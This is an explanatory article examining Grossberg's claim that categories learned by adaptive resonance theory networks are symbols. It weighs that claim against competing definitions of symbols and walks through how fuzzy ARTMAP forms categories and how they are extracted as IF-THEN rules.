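# Are the categories a neural network learns interpretable symbols?

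## The claim that each learned category is a symbol

A category in a neural network is what the network has learned to treat as one kind of thing, so that many different photographs of dogs, for example, all produce the same internal response. A symbol is, roughly, a token, such as a word or a letter in an equation, that people can recognise when it recurs, that stands for something, and that combines with other tokens. Researchers in artificial intelligence and cognitive science have long disagreed about whether learned categories are symbols and whether a person who looks inside a network can make sense of them.

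Stephen Grossberg of Boston University, who builds mathematical models of the brain, introduced adaptive resonance theory (ART) in 1976. ART is a family of networks that add a new category when an input matches no stored one well enough. In *Neural network models of autonomous adaptive intelligence and artificial general intelligence*, Grossberg (2025) wrote that "each learned category is a symbol", and he applies this to even the simplest versions of ART that learn categories. In the same article he calls ART trustworthy because it is explainable.

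The remark about symbols comes in an account of how children learn language. Grossberg describes a model, ChatSOME (Self-Organizing MEaning), in which a learner links sentences such as "Mommy throws ball" to the scene in view and the feelings it arouses. He offers it as an alternative to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which in his view do not know what they are talking about. His evidence against them includes a result from Petrov and colleagues' *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), which reported that leading models scored below 5% on average on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Newer systems have overtaken that result. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that two companies claimed full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2026. The claim that ART categories are symbols does not depend on how well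 language models score.

Grossberg presents ChatSOME, and the ART networks inside it, as examples of neural-symbolic computing. He quotes Wang and colleagues (2024) on the hope behind that field, which is to combine the reasoning and interpretability of symbols with the robust learning of neural networks. Almost immediately afterward, he gives the claim that each learned category is a symbol as his reason for including ART in the field.

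### Recognition categories

Grossberg's full term is "recognition category". The simplest ART network has two layers. Units in the lower layer respond to features of the input, such as the boundaries and surfaces in a visual scene. Units in the upper layer, the category nodes, compete until only one of them, or a small group, remains active. The winner sends a stored pattern back down as an expectation of which features are present. If the expectation and the input match well enough, the two layers keep each other active (the "resonance" in the theory's name) and the network learns. If they differ too much, the node drops out and another takes its place, possibly one that has never represented anything.

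A parameter called vigilance sets how much agreement is enough. Grossberg (2020), in *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence*, illustrates its effect with simulations that he and Gail Carpenter published in 1987. They gave a network the first twenty letters of the alphabet as black and white pixel patterns. With vigilance at 0.5, the network formed four categories, one of which contained A, B, C and D. With vigilance at 0.8, it formed nine, and C no longer shared a category with A and B. At the maximum setting of 1, every letter gets its own category. Since the letters were the same each time, the number of categories and what falls under each depend on the vigilance setting as well as on the world.

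A teacher can also change the boundaries between categories. In the encyclopedia entry *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, Grossberg (2000) points out that E and F look much alike and that the distinction between them is cultural. A network that works directly from pixels may well put both in one category until someone tells it that "E" is the wrong answer for an F. Grossberg also describes how a single network can learn a broad category for faces and narrow ones for particular people. So a recognition category may or may not match a kind that people already have a word for.

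### Neural-symbolic integration and interpretability

Neural-symbolic integration is research that combines learning in neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or logic. In their 2005 survey, *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration*, Bader and Hitzler say it is needed because the expert knowledge a network learns from raw data is hidden in its structure and connection weights, where nobody can directly analyse, reuse or improve it. They also say there is no easy way to give a network existing human knowledge before training.

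Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2017), in *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, describe the remedy as a cycle in which researchers translate existing knowledge into the network, let it learn more from examples, use it to reason, and finally extract what it has learned in symbolic form. According to the paper, the last step provides explanation. Many projects cover only part of the cycle.

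SHRUTI, one of the older systems in Bader and Hitzler's survey, illustrates what the field usually expects of a symbol. Shastri and Ajjanagadde proposed it in 1993 as a network that encodes facts and rules. In the survey's example, the rules are that whoever receives a thing owns it and that whoever owns a thing can sell it, and one of the facts is that John gave Josephine a book. It follows that Josephine can sell the book. The same token for Josephine fills the recipient's place in one statement, the owner's place in the next and the seller's place in the last. People wrote that knowledge into SHRUTI, whereas a simple ART network forms its categories from its inputs, without being given Josephine or any other term. This is attractive because no designer has to choose the terms in advance, but it also means that nothing guarantees a category can fill different roles in different statements,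 as the Josephine token does.

Interpretability researchers try to find what inside a trained network led to its output, and to explain it in terms a person can follow. Grossberg uses the word "explainable", and his complaint about deep learning best shows what he means by it. In deep learning, now the dominant method, a network with many layers learns by passing an error signal backwards through its connections. Grossberg wrote in 2020 that even when such a network predicts correctly, nobody knows on what basis it did so, or whether its predictions about related data will be right. He concludes that people should not rely on it for urgent medical or financial decisions. An explanation in this sense has to account for the current output, and it should also help someone predict future ones.

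### Two separate claims

Grossberg claims that a learned category is a symbol, and that learned categories of this kind make a network's behaviour explainable. His argument for the second claim does not rely on the first. It is easy to infer the second from the first, though, because people can read most of the symbols they meet every day, and because the passage Grossberg quotes from Wang and colleagues lists interpretability among the advantages of symbolic representation.

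Grossberg's 2020 version of the argument starts from how an ART network learns. When a category node sends down its expectation, the network suppresses the input features that the expectation does not contain. The features that remain active form the "critical feature pattern", the part of the input to which the network attends. The network learns only during resonance, by adjusting the connections between the node and this pattern. The pattern therefore records what the category has learned, and a person who inspects it can also see which features the category will prime the next time it becomes active. If a second network learns to attach an outcome to each category, the features in a category's pattern control the prediction, because the prediction passes through the category.

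Grossberg's example is a hospital that wants to predict how long its patients will stay. Categories on the input side cover combinations of symptoms, treatments and test results, and each leads to a predicted length of stay. He has in mind fuzzy ARTMAP, a version of ART in which an engineer can turn the learned weights into IF-THEN rules at any point in training. These rules specify which features matter and how far each may vary. Grossberg thinks they would make a hospital more willing to trust the predictions. He argues that deep learning offers nothing comparable to inspect, because every input passes through the same weights and the network forms no attended pattern.

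This is a serious argument, and it is more specific than most appeals to transparency because it identifies what to look at. It is an argument from design, though, and Grossberg supports it with simulations, not with trials in which people read the patterns and then try to predict what the network will do. It also relies on the assumption that the features mean something to the reader. In the hospital example they do, because a doctor knows what a symptom is. In the alphabet simulation the features are pixels, and the pattern for the category that holds A, B, C and D consists of the black pixels left after the network dropped those its members do not share. Anyone can print that pattern, but it would be hard to say what it represents or to guess at a glance which other letters the network will put in that category. Grossberg himself writes in his encyclopedia entry that individual features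 have no meaning on their own, "just like the pixels in a picture".

A category could therefore be a symbol without being interpretable. Scholars can tell apart the signs of Linear A, the script of Minoan Crete, and see them recur in combinations. They have little doubt that the signs are symbols, although nobody can read the texts. A category node might likewise respond reliably to one kind of thing and feed into further processing, while its stored pattern covers thousands of features that no person could interpret. Grossberg's classification of models implies something close to this. In his 2025 article, he counts the Transformer, the design on which today's language models rest, as another example of neural-symbolic computing, yet he dismisses the deep learning that helps to create those models as "not explainable". He does not say that a Transformer's categories are symbols, but a system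 can evidently be neural-symbolic, as he uses the term, and still be opaque.

B could also hold where A fails. For example, one node in the hospital network might store the pattern "over seventy, with a high fever" and lead to the prediction of a long stay. A doctor who reads this learns why the network predicted a long stay for the patient in bed four, and can tell which of tomorrow's patients will get the same prediction. The node doesn't need to be able to take a place in a new statement, as the token for Josephine can. If a symbol must be able to do that, the node may explain the prediction without being a symbol. Grossberg also doesn't limit explainability to categories. He suggests in 2020 that the most explainable representations in his models are perhaps percepts, meaning the completed boundaries and filled-in coloured surfaces that make up a visual scene. These form before the network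 assigns anything to a category.

### What Grossberg means by "symbol"

Whether A is true depends on what a symbol is, and the 2025 article does not define the term. It does describe two relevant uses of categories. An associative map connects the visual category of a ball with the category of its spoken name, and a working memory holds several word categories in order, so that the learner can say "mommy throws ball". Both uses need further networks on top of the one that learns the categories. Grossberg's sentence, however, is about the simplest category-learning versions of ART, which have neither the map nor the working memory. A category's name or its place in a sentence therefore cannot be what makes it a symbol in those versions.

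Grossberg comes closest to defining a symbol in the 2000 encyclopedia entry. He calls the activity that remains in the upper layer after the competition a "compressed representation" and adds in brackets that it is "also called a recognition category, or a symbol". In a later section on reconciling distributed and symbolic representations, he argues against people who held that a single system could process either features spread over many units or symbols, but not both. He replies that ART does both, because resonance ties the spread-out features in the lower layer to the compressed category in the upper one. The 2020 article says a little more cautiously that categories "play the role of symbols", and it adds a condition to compression. Categories play this role in that they compress the knowledge contained in the rules and also serve to read out predictions.

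The entry adds that a category, because it is compressed, cannot represent the "contents" of the experience. Grossberg calls the activity in the upper layer the symbol, and by his own account the contents are not in it. Someone who had only the symbol would know only that category 1 was active. For an explanation, he tells people to inspect the pattern of features in the lower layer and the weights that link the two layers.

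If "symbol" just means a compressed representation, claim A is true of every ART network by definition. It is then also true of a program that sorts a shop's customers into numbered clusters, since a cluster number compresses a customer's record in much the same way, but few people would say that such a program had learned symbols. Claim A can be a discovery about ART only if "symbol" means more than a compressed representation.

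## What something must do to count as a symbol

Grossberg never sets out a step-by-step argument that a learned category is a symbol, but his descriptions of ART supply the materials for one. A charitable version goes like this:

1. A category node is discrete: it either wins the competition in the upper layer or it doesn't.
2. Members of one kind reactivate the same node each time they appear.
3. The node stands for that kind.
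4. Later processing uses the node's activity.
5. Anything that meets these four conditions is a symbol.
6. So a category node is a symbol.

Steps 1 to 4 are about the network, and most of their claims could be checked by running one. Step 5 is about the word "symbol" and causes most of the difficulty. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) reports the AI researcher Luc Steels's view that the word has caused what is probably one of the biggest terminological confusions in the history of science, because computer scientists and linguists mean different things by it.

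### Symbols as parts of expressions

The computer scientists' sense owes most to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence. Their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), defines a "physical symbol system" as a machine that arranges physical patterns, called symbols, into larger structures called expressions, for example by putting one symbol next to another. The machine also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions.

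Two definitions connect these structures to something beyond themselves. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry that process out, as a computer does when it runs a stored program. Newell and Simon then add five requirements:

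- A symbol may designate any expression whatsoever.
- Some expression designates each process the machine can perform.
- The machine can create any expression and modify it in any way.
- Expressions last until something changes or deletes them.
- The machine can hold an essentially unlimited number of them.

Newell and Simon note that a physical symbol system looks very much like a general-purpose computer, because they were trying to state what people already knew about such machines. They hypothesized that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action.

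Newell returns to the definition in *Physical symbol systems* (1980) and points out that this notion of a symbol is internal to that of a symbol system. The claim that it also covers the symbols people use every day is therefore a further hypothesis. It also follows that whether a category node is a symbol depends on what the rest of the machine can do with it, so nobody can settle the question by looking at the node alone.

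Designation is the easiest requirement for ART to meet. The winning node affects what the network attends to and learns next, and Newell and Simon would probably accept this as behaviour that depends on the object. But in the simplest ART network the nodes compete until one remains, so two categories never stand in any relation to each other, and a node is never part of an expression. The weights determine what a node responds to, and only more learning can change them, so the network can't reassign a node to another kind of thing the way a programmer can reuse a variable name.

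In the letter simulation, the network formed nine categories with vigilance at 0.8, so a layer with one winner at a time has nine states in which it recognises something. If the network could hold three categories in order, as Grossberg's working memory does with words, there would be 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 arrangements. A tenth category would add one state to the single-winner layer but 271 arrangements to the sequences of three. Newell and Simon's demand for an unlimited stock of expressions requires this kind of growth, which a network cannot achieve just by learning more categories.

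David Touretzky, a neural network researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar objection. He was open to the idea that networks could handle symbols, and in *Issues in Symbol Processing* (1987) he suggested that progress with them might require researchers to reimplement the symbolic level rather than reject it. But in *The Hearts of Symbols* (1993) he denied that a trained detector is a symbol. His example was a model by Terry Regier that learned spatial prepositions such as "above" from cartoon images of two objects. Built-in hardware measured properties such as the angle of the line between the objects' centres of mass, and training adjusted the model until it output 1 whenever the relation was present.

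This "above" detector appears to meet the conditions in Grossberg's favour about as well as a category node does, but Touretzky says the model contains no symbols. For him, symbols are things that combine to form systematic, combinatorial representations, a requirement Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had made famous in their 1988 critique of neural networks. He gives the example of the word "heart". A vision system might learn to recognise the organ perfectly and still be no help with artichoke hearts or the heart of an argument, uses that he thinks a theory of symbols has to explain.

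### Symbols as conventions

A second tradition starts from the signs people use to communicate. *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* (Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues, 2021) takes its definition from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who sorted signs by how they get their meaning. An icon resembles what it stands for, as a portrait does. An index has a physical or temporal connection to what it stands for, as a weathervane has to the wind. A symbol depends only on agreement, as a flag does to stand for a country. A symbol in this sense always involves a sign, its meaning, and someone to whom it has that meaning.

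On Peirce's scheme, a category node seems to be an index, because the input activates it much as the wind turns a weathercock. The stored pattern is somewhat like an icon, because it resembles what the category's members have in common. Neither relation depends on convention. If an experimenter decides to call node 4 "dog", that creates a convention, but only for the experimenter. Santoro and colleagues would accept the node as a symbol on this basis, because they hold that anything can be a symbol to a fluent symbol user. The node would then be a symbol for the person looking into the network, but whether it is also one for the network would remain open.

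This complaint differs from Touretzky's, and a working memory that strings categories together would not answer it. A partial reply is possible, because Santoro and colleagues allow that an interpreter may settle a convention internally, without a second party. But they also expect a fluent user to understand that a meaning could be different and to change it for a purpose. They don't count it as the same achievement when a learning system's meanings shift because researchers have fed it new data, which is how an ART category shifts.

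Santoro and colleagues require only that people can treat a token as a member of a discrete set, even if the token itself varies continuously. For example, a speaker can make a word sarcastic through small, continuous changes of pitch and volume, and listeners treat the result as meaningful. Touretzky makes a related observation about networks that Jeffrey Elman trained on sequences, where a "symbol" is a cluster of nearby activity patterns, slightly different in each context. So ART's separate node for each category is no great advantage in meeting the discreteness requirement. A pattern spread over hundreds of units in a deep network might work just as well.

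Silver and Mitchell (2023), in *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*, also treat symbols primarily as tools of communication, and they separate symbols from categories more sharply than anyone else here. They define a concept as an object, a collection of objects or an abstract idea that an agent can learn and represent, and a symbol as a mark, sign or object that refers to a concept. The word "peach" is therefore a symbol, and the category of peaches is the concept it refers to. They also distinguish the neural activity that encodes the symbol, such as the look of the written word (the "symrep"), from the activity that encodes the concept (the "conrep"). A person who sees a peach will have the conrep, whether or not the word comes to mind. Small children ask for an apple with gestures before they know what it is called, which Silver and Mitchell take as evidence that people can do simple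 reasoning with concepts before they share a symbol for them.

An ART category that forms from the sight of things, with no word attached, sounds like a conrep. But the best case for Grossberg's claim may also come from Silver and Mitchell, who suggest that a symrep need only encode a thing's identity and can then serve as an index that calls up the much larger conrep. Grossberg's category node has nearly the same relation to the features below it. Silver and Mitchell also wonder whether children form private "proto-symbols" before they learn words, though they leave the question open. A category node could be a proto-symbol in this sense, since it represents a kind of thing internally but has no public sign attached to it yet.

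One of Silver and Mitchell's experiments suggests that a token which only tells one kind from another leaves out relations that reasoning needs. They trained recurrent networks to do arithmetic on images of handwritten digits and, in some versions, to identify each digit along the way. The networks used one of two output codes. In a "one-hot" code, one active unit marks the digit, much as one node marks an ART category. In a "thermometer" code, the number of active units equals the digit, so a 5 activates five units. Both codes identify the digit without ambiguity, but only the thermometer code also represents 5 as more than 4. Networks trained with it were more accurate in all four arithmetic operations, including on new combinations of digits. Silver and Mitchell chose the thermometer code themselves, so the result doesn't show that a network will find a good code unaided.

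### Whether the claim is too cheap

Simon later took a much broader view of symbols. In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) respond to researchers who thought that everyday actions, such as avoiding obstacles, involve no symbols. They argue that a pattern is a symbol when it can designate something, and that something counts as a pattern if the system can compare it with another and tell whether the two are alike. The sight of a cat may create an internal symbol for the animal, separate from any symbol for the word. A symbol, they write, "can as readily consist of the activation of a neuron" as of a tiny magnetic field. They count Rodney Brooks's mobile robots, which halt or turn in response to sonar readings, as orthodox symbol systems, and they say that DNA represents its information symbolically.

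If that is the standard, a category node is a symbol, but a thermostat's electrical contact seems to be one too. The contact closes whenever the room gets colder than the setting, and the heating uses it. It stands for cold in the sense that the heating's behavior depends on the cold. The "dog" output of an ordinary image classifier also meets the standard, because it responds to many different dogs and the rest of the program acts on it. Grossberg's criticisms of deep learning apply to such classifiers. If their outputs are symbols too, then the fact that an ART category is a symbol is no reason to prefer ART.

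Knowing that a network belongs to the neural-symbolic field doesn't help narrow down what counts as a symbol. Grossberg counts the Transformer as a member, but membership may require little. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field, sorts 43 conference papers using a scheme by the computer scientist Henry Kautz. Thirteen fall under his loosest type, in which the input and output are symbolic and all the processing in between is neural. A language model that takes in words and gives out words would qualify, whatever happens inside it. If the Transformer is neural-symbolic only in this sense, that label doesn't show whether its learned categories are symbols.

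Vera and Simon's broad use of the word "symbol" extended to ALVINN, a neural network that steered a vehicle from camera images. In *Reconstructing physical symbol systems*, Touretzky and Pomerleau (1994) replied that forcing ALVINN into their "already bulging symbolist tent" stretched Newell and Simon's hypothesis too far. According to Santoro and colleagues, Touretzky and Pomerleau's underlying worry was that the concept is useless if anything that designates is a symbol. By the end of their own article, Vera and Simon do ask for more than designation. They say that intelligent behaviour needs a system that can build complex structures out of its patterns, store them and modify them. Neither a thermostat nor the simplest ART network can do this.

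The best reply to the objection is to accept the thin sense of "symbol" and infer very little from it. If calling the thermostat's contact a symbol means only that its state recurs, tracks something and has effects, the description is true and harmless. Others have defended similar views. Santoro and colleagues prefer to ask how a system engages with symbols rather than whether it does, since the abilities come in degrees. In *Situated action*, a response to Vera and Simon, Clancey (1993) grants that the word can usefully cover neural maps as well as words and smoke signals. He adds that a science of symbols must then distinguish forms of representing by their structure, how they develop and how they interact.

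This reply succeeds, and it makes Grossberg's sentence true, but it also removes most of the reasons for caring about that sentence. A category that is a symbol in the thin sense may not take part in new statements, support reasoning or make sense to a reader. Someone who wants those benefits from ART needs separate evidence for each.

### The five tests

These authors disagree about what makes something a symbol, so it is more useful to check the requirements one at a time. The five tests below are a working list drawn from their accounts and from the practice of interpretability research. None of these authors proposes this exact list.

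| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Identity | Does the same internal state recur for things of one kind, so that an observer can pick it out again? |
| Reference | Does the state stand for something through the system's own connections, and not only through an observer's label? |
| Combination | Can the state join others in new arrangements and keep its meaning there? |
| Causal role | If someone changes the state, does the output change as its supposed meaning predicts? |
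| Readability | Can a person who inspects the state say what it stands for and predict what the network will do? |

The identity test comes from Vera and Simon's requirement that a system be able to tell same from different. Elman's clusters can pass it, because states don't have to match exactly to count as the same. The settings must stay fixed during the test, since C's category in the letter simulation depended on the vigilance setting.

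The reference test combines Newell and Simon's idea of designation with the worry behind Stevan Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, that a token may have meaning only for the people who interpret it. The test does not require a convention, so one of Peirce's indices can pass. This is a concession to Grossberg, since requiring a convention would make nearly every learned category fail regardless of what it does.

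Newell and Simon share one requirement with Touretzky, which is that symbols can be combined. Santoro and colleagues cite work in which human adults handled new combinations correctly only 70 to 90% of the time, even in relatively simple domains, so it would be unfair to demand perfection from a network. A network that handles most new combinations but fails on some partly meets the requirement.

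The test of causal role also comes from designation, since a state that designates must affect behaviour. The method comes from interpretability researchers, who switch a unit off, or force it on, and see what happens to the output. The intervention matters because a state can correlate with an output without causing it. People make this mistake about their own actions. Silver and Mitchell cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that the reasons we give for our actions are often not what caused them.

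Many researchers would include readability in the definition of a symbol. Saker and colleagues say that symbolic systems represent information explicitly, in terms a human can in principle understand, such as the rule that every square is a rectangle. They found that 25 of the 43 papers they reviewed presented interpretability as a benefit of the neural-symbolic design. But they usually relied on how each paper presented its own work, so the figure measures how often researchers expect the benefit rather than how often readers get it. Linear A is a good reason to keep readability separate from combination, because its signs combine into sequences that no one has deciphered.

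Identity, reference and combination matter mainly for whether a category is a symbol, while readability matters mainly for whether it helps to explain the network. Causal role matters for both, because a symbol has to be used and a faithful explanation has to give a cause. The same thing can do well on some of these criteria and badly on others. The thermostat's contact is readable, since anyone who knows what it does can predict the heating from it, and it has a causal role, since forcing it closed turns the heating on, but it doesn't combine with anything.

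The category that held A, B, C and D in the letter simulation does worse. It meets the identity criterion while vigilance stays at 0.5, and it refers at least in the thin sense, since those four letters and no others in the set activate it. It has a modest causal role, because forcing its node on would change the network's expected input. It fails on combination because the simplest network has nothing for it to combine with. Its pattern of shared pixels is weakly readable at best.

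## How Fuzzy ARTMAP learns a category and how it is read as a rule

Fuzzy ARTMAP is the best case for Grossberg's claim that learned categories explain a network, because an engineer can write each category as an IF-THEN rule. How much a rule explains depends on how the network formed the category. One part of the algorithm, fuzzy ART, sorts inputs into categories without labels. A second part attaches a label to each category and starts a new search when the label is wrong.

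*Fuzzy ART* (Carpenter, Grossberg and Rosen, 1991) extended the kind of ART network that had sorted the black and white letters so that it could take features with any value between 0 and 1, such as a patient's rescaled age or blood pressure. "Fuzzy" refers to fuzzy set theory, in which a thing can partly belong to a set. *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications* (Brito da Silva, Elnabarawy and Wunsch, 2019) calls fuzzy ART arguably the most widely used ART model.

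### From an input to a category

The network first appends the complement, 1 − a, of every feature value a to the input, so that the two values (0.6, 0.4) become (0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6). The first half records how far each feature is present and the second half how far it is absent. This "complement coding" also gives every input with M features the same total, M.

Each category node has one weight for each of these numbers. Before a node has learned anything, all its weights are 1 and the node is "uncommitted". When an input I arrives, the network calculates a choice value T for every node from that node's weights w:

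T = |I ∧ w| / (α + |w|)

The sign ∧ means taking the smaller of the two numbers at each position, the bars mean adding up the entries, and α is a small positive constant. The node with the highest choice value wins, and the activity of all the others drops to zero.

The winner still has to pass the vigilance check. The network calculates how well the input matches it:

match = |I ∧ w| / |I|

If the match is at least as high as the vigilance setting ρ, a number between 0 and 1, the network enters resonance and updates the category's weights. Otherwise, the network resets. It excludes the winner until the next input and tests the node with the next highest choice value. The search always finds a category if an uncommitted node remains, because that node matches any input perfectly. Its weights are all 1, so the smaller of the weight and the input at each position is always the input value.

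Only the winner's weights change:

new w = β(I ∧ old w) + (1 − β)(old w)

Here β is the learning rate. At β = 1, which Carpenter and her co-authors call fast learning, each new weight is the smaller of the input and the old weight. At any learning rate, a weight never increases. This restriction is a large part of fuzzy ART's solution to what Grossberg calls the stability-plasticity dilemma, the problem of learning quickly without losing what one has already learned, which he developed ART to solve. Under fast learning, a category can widen, but it still covers every input it has accepted.

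### Why the weights describe a box

Suppose a category's first input is (0.2, 0.6). Its weights become that input in complement code, (0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.4). The second input is (0.5, 0.3), which is coded as (0.5, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7). Taking the smaller of the old weight and the coded input at each position gives new weights of (0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.4).

The first two weights are the lowest values of the two features so far. The last two are the lowest complements, which belong to the highest values, so subtracting them from 1 gives the highest values so far, 0.5 and 0.6. The category therefore covers 0.2–0.5 on feature 1 and 0.3–0.6 on feature 2. These ranges form a rectangle on a graph of the two features, and with more features they form a box in more dimensions. Under fast learning, this is the smallest box that holds every input the category has accepted. With β at 0.5, an edge would move only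 halfway towards a new input, which could end up outside its own category's box.

Carpenter and colleagues define the size of a box as the sum of its widths. Here it is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, which is also M minus the sum of the weights. The match value is 1 − S/M, where S is the size the box would have after stretching to include the input. From this they proved that no box can grow to a size larger than M(1 − ρ).

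Vigilance in fuzzy ART limits the sum of a box's widths but sets no separate limit on each width. With a hundred features and vigilance at 0.7, the sum can be at most 30, so a category could span the full range of thirty features while holding each of the other seventy to one exact value. Every input inside a box gets the same match, whether it lies in the middle or in a corner, and the weights don't identify a typical member.

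The choice formula can be read in a similar way. When α is close to 0, the choice value is nearly 1 for any input inside a box. For an input outside the box, the value is lower the further the box would have to stretch to include it. If an input lies inside several boxes, the smallest has the highest choice value because α is above 0, so the network chooses it.

All this depends on complement coding. In one simulation, Carpenter and her co-authors drew random points from a square and set vigilance at 0.4. Eight rectangles eventually covered the whole square, and the network added no more. When they presented the same points without complement coding, the weights shrank towards zero. Categories with weights near zero rarely pass the vigilance check, so the network kept creating new ones.

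### One input at two vigilance settings

Suppose the network has the category above and one other, which has so far accepted only the input (0.9, 0.9). The next input is (0.6, 0.4). With α small enough to ignore, the two categories compare as follows.

| Candidate | Weights | Choice value | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 0.2–0.5 by 0.3–0.6 | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.4) | 1.3/1.4 = 0.93 | 1.3/2 = 0.65 |
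| Point at (0.9, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.2/2 = 0.60 | 1.2/2 = 0.60 |
| Uncommitted node | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/2 = 1 |

The box wins. If vigilance is 0.6, its match of 0.65 is high enough, and the box grows to 0.2–0.6 by 0.3–0.6. If vigilance is 0.7, the network resets the box, tries the point at (0.9, 0.9), resets that too, and assigns the input to the uncommitted node. The size limit at 0.7 is 0.6, which the box has already reached, so it can't expand to include any input outside its edges.

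The two networks have the same history and received the same input, but one now has two categories and the other has three. As in the letter simulation, the set of categories depends on vigilance, so if each category is a symbol, an engineer has added a symbol by changing the vigilance parameter.

The order of the inputs also affects the categories. For example, if the points (0.1, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.5) arrive from left to right with vigilance at 0.7, the first two share a category and the third gets its own. If they arrive from right to left, the middle point joins the one on the right instead. *Fuzzy ARTMAP*, the 1992 paper that introduced the full network, uses this to improve predictions by training the system several times on different orders and letting the versions vote. However, a reader then has several sets of categories to interpret instead of one.

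### A label for each category

Fuzzy ARTMAP joins two fuzzy ART modules, one for the inputs and one for the correct answers. A "map field" between them connects each input category to each answer. The connections all start at 1. In the fast version, the first correct answer paired with a category leaves that category's connection to the answer at 1 and cuts its others to 0, so each category predicts one answer. Several categories can predict the same answer. For example, "long hospital stay" might have a dozen categories, for patients who stay long for different reasons.

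When the winning category predicts the wrong label, the network starts a process called match tracking. Suppose the box in the example has the label "short stay", vigilance is 0.6, and the input (0.6, 0.4) describes a patient who stayed for a long time. The box wins and its match of 0.65 passes the vigilance check, but its prediction is wrong. The network raises vigilance to just above 0.65, the smallest increase that rules out the box, and keeps searching. The point at (0.9, 0.9) has a match of 0.60, which would have passed before but is now too low, even if its label is right. The network assigns the input to an uncommitted node and gives that node the label "long stay". Vigilance returns to 0.6 for the next patient.

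Carpenter, Grossberg and Reynolds (1995) describe match tracking as giving up just enough generalisation to correct an error. It lets the network learn one prediction for a rare case and another for the common cases that resemble it. Noisy data can then produce too many categories, so they developed a slower version in which each connection in the map field gradually learns to estimate the probability of a label. A category can then predict "long stay" with a probability of 80%, for instance, which suits a hospital where similar patients often have different outcomes.

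Their experiments also show that the predictions depend only loosely on the categories. In the first, they drew 1,000 training points from two overlapping clusters, one for each class, and ran the network on them in two ways. One produced eight categories on average, and the other let the network grow to twenty and then adjusted only the probabilities. On a score where 1 is perfect, the results were nearly the same, at 0.984 with eight categories and 0.979 with twenty.

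In a second experiment, the points came from six clusters arranged in a ring. The network found the six regions but used 26 categories on average, so categories and clusters did not correspond one to one. The boxes are better understood as tiles that together cover the area of each class, and their number depends on the shape of that area and on the settings.

### Reading a box as a rule

To print a category as a rule, an engineer copies out the edges of its box and adds its label. If the input (0.6, 0.4) had been another short stay, and had joined the box at vigilance 0.6, the rule would be:

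IF feature 1 is between 0.2 and 0.6 AND feature 2 is between 0.3 and 0.6, THEN short stay.

Suppose feature 1 is age on a scale from 0 to 100 years, and feature 2 is systolic blood pressure on a scale from 80 to 180. The rule predicts a short stay for patients aged 20 to 60 with a pressure between 110 and 140. If a category grows to cover every value of a feature, both of that feature's weights fall to 0 and the engineer can leave it out of the rule, so broad categories tend to have short rules.

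This explains the label by identifying the ranges that led to it, which a list of connection strengths can't do. It also doesn't need a second model to approximate what the first one did. The label reaches the output through the winning node, so someone who switched that node off could work out from the remaining boxes what the network would predict instead.

But one rule doesn't determine what the network will predict. A rule's ranges show where accepted inputs have been, and the network can apply the label outside them. Before the box grew, its rule would have stopped at 0.5 on feature 1, yet the network at vigilance 0.6 would have predicted "short stay" for the input at 0.6. The network can also predict a different label inside the ranges. If a patient at (0.4, 0.4) stays long, match tracking creates a new category at that point, inside the "short stay" box, and from then on the smaller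 category wins there, although the rule for the larger box is unchanged. To predict the output reliably, a reader needs all the boxes, the choice formula and the vigilance setting, which is manageable with eight boxes but much harder with several hundred.

In 1991 Carpenter and her co-authors called the winning node "the category, or symbol, of the input pattern" and compared ART with production systems, programs that store IF-THEN rules and apply whichever fits the situation. They saw ARTMAP as a new type of expert system that organises itself. The comparison with production systems is only half right, because a Fuzzy ARTMAP box works like the IF part of a rule, but the THEN part is a label that no other rule takes as a condition. In a production system, the result of one rule can satisfy the condition of another, as with SHRUTI's rules about owning and selling.

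### Carpenter and Tan's rule extraction

A trained network may have too many boxes to read easily, with edges at values like 0.3172. Carpenter and Tan (1993), in *Rule Extraction, Fuzzy ARTMAP, and Medical Databases*, addressed both problems. They first pruned the network by giving each category a confidence index, which reflects how useful and accurate the category is, and removing every category whose index was below a threshold. They then quantized the weights, moving each one to the nearest of a few fixed levels, so that a rule could use terms such as "low" or "medium" instead of decimals.

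On the Pima Indian Diabetes database, a medical prediction problem, the pruned networks were about a third of the size of the originals and performed better. Quantizing the weights made predictions on test data only slightly worse. Pruning leaves fewer rules to read, but its success also makes it harder to claim that each learned category is a useful symbol, because about two thirds of the categories on this problem were unnecessary or harmful.

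Quantizing a rule can exclude cases that the original category covered. In the example, rounding to five levels (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) changes the box from 0.2–0.6 by 0.3–0.6 to 0.25–0.5 on both features. The new rule, "low to medium", is easier to remember, but it leaves out the patient at (0.6, 0.4), whom the category had just grown to include. Rules extracted this way are faithful to the simplified network, so they describe the system in use only if the hospital adopts that network instead of keeping the slightly more accurate original.

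By 1995 the pair had added tests on classifying mushrooms and recognising DNA promoters, the stretches where a cell starts to copy a gene. They compared the network's predictions with those of several other methods, including a decision tree and a network trained by backpropagation, the error-correcting method that deep learning uses. They also compared their rules with those from two methods that extract rules from backpropagation networks. They concluded that ARTMAP gives compact sets of comprehensible rules that do well against the alternatives in accuracy and complexity. Simulations can measure accuracy and count rules, but they can't show whether people understand the rules.

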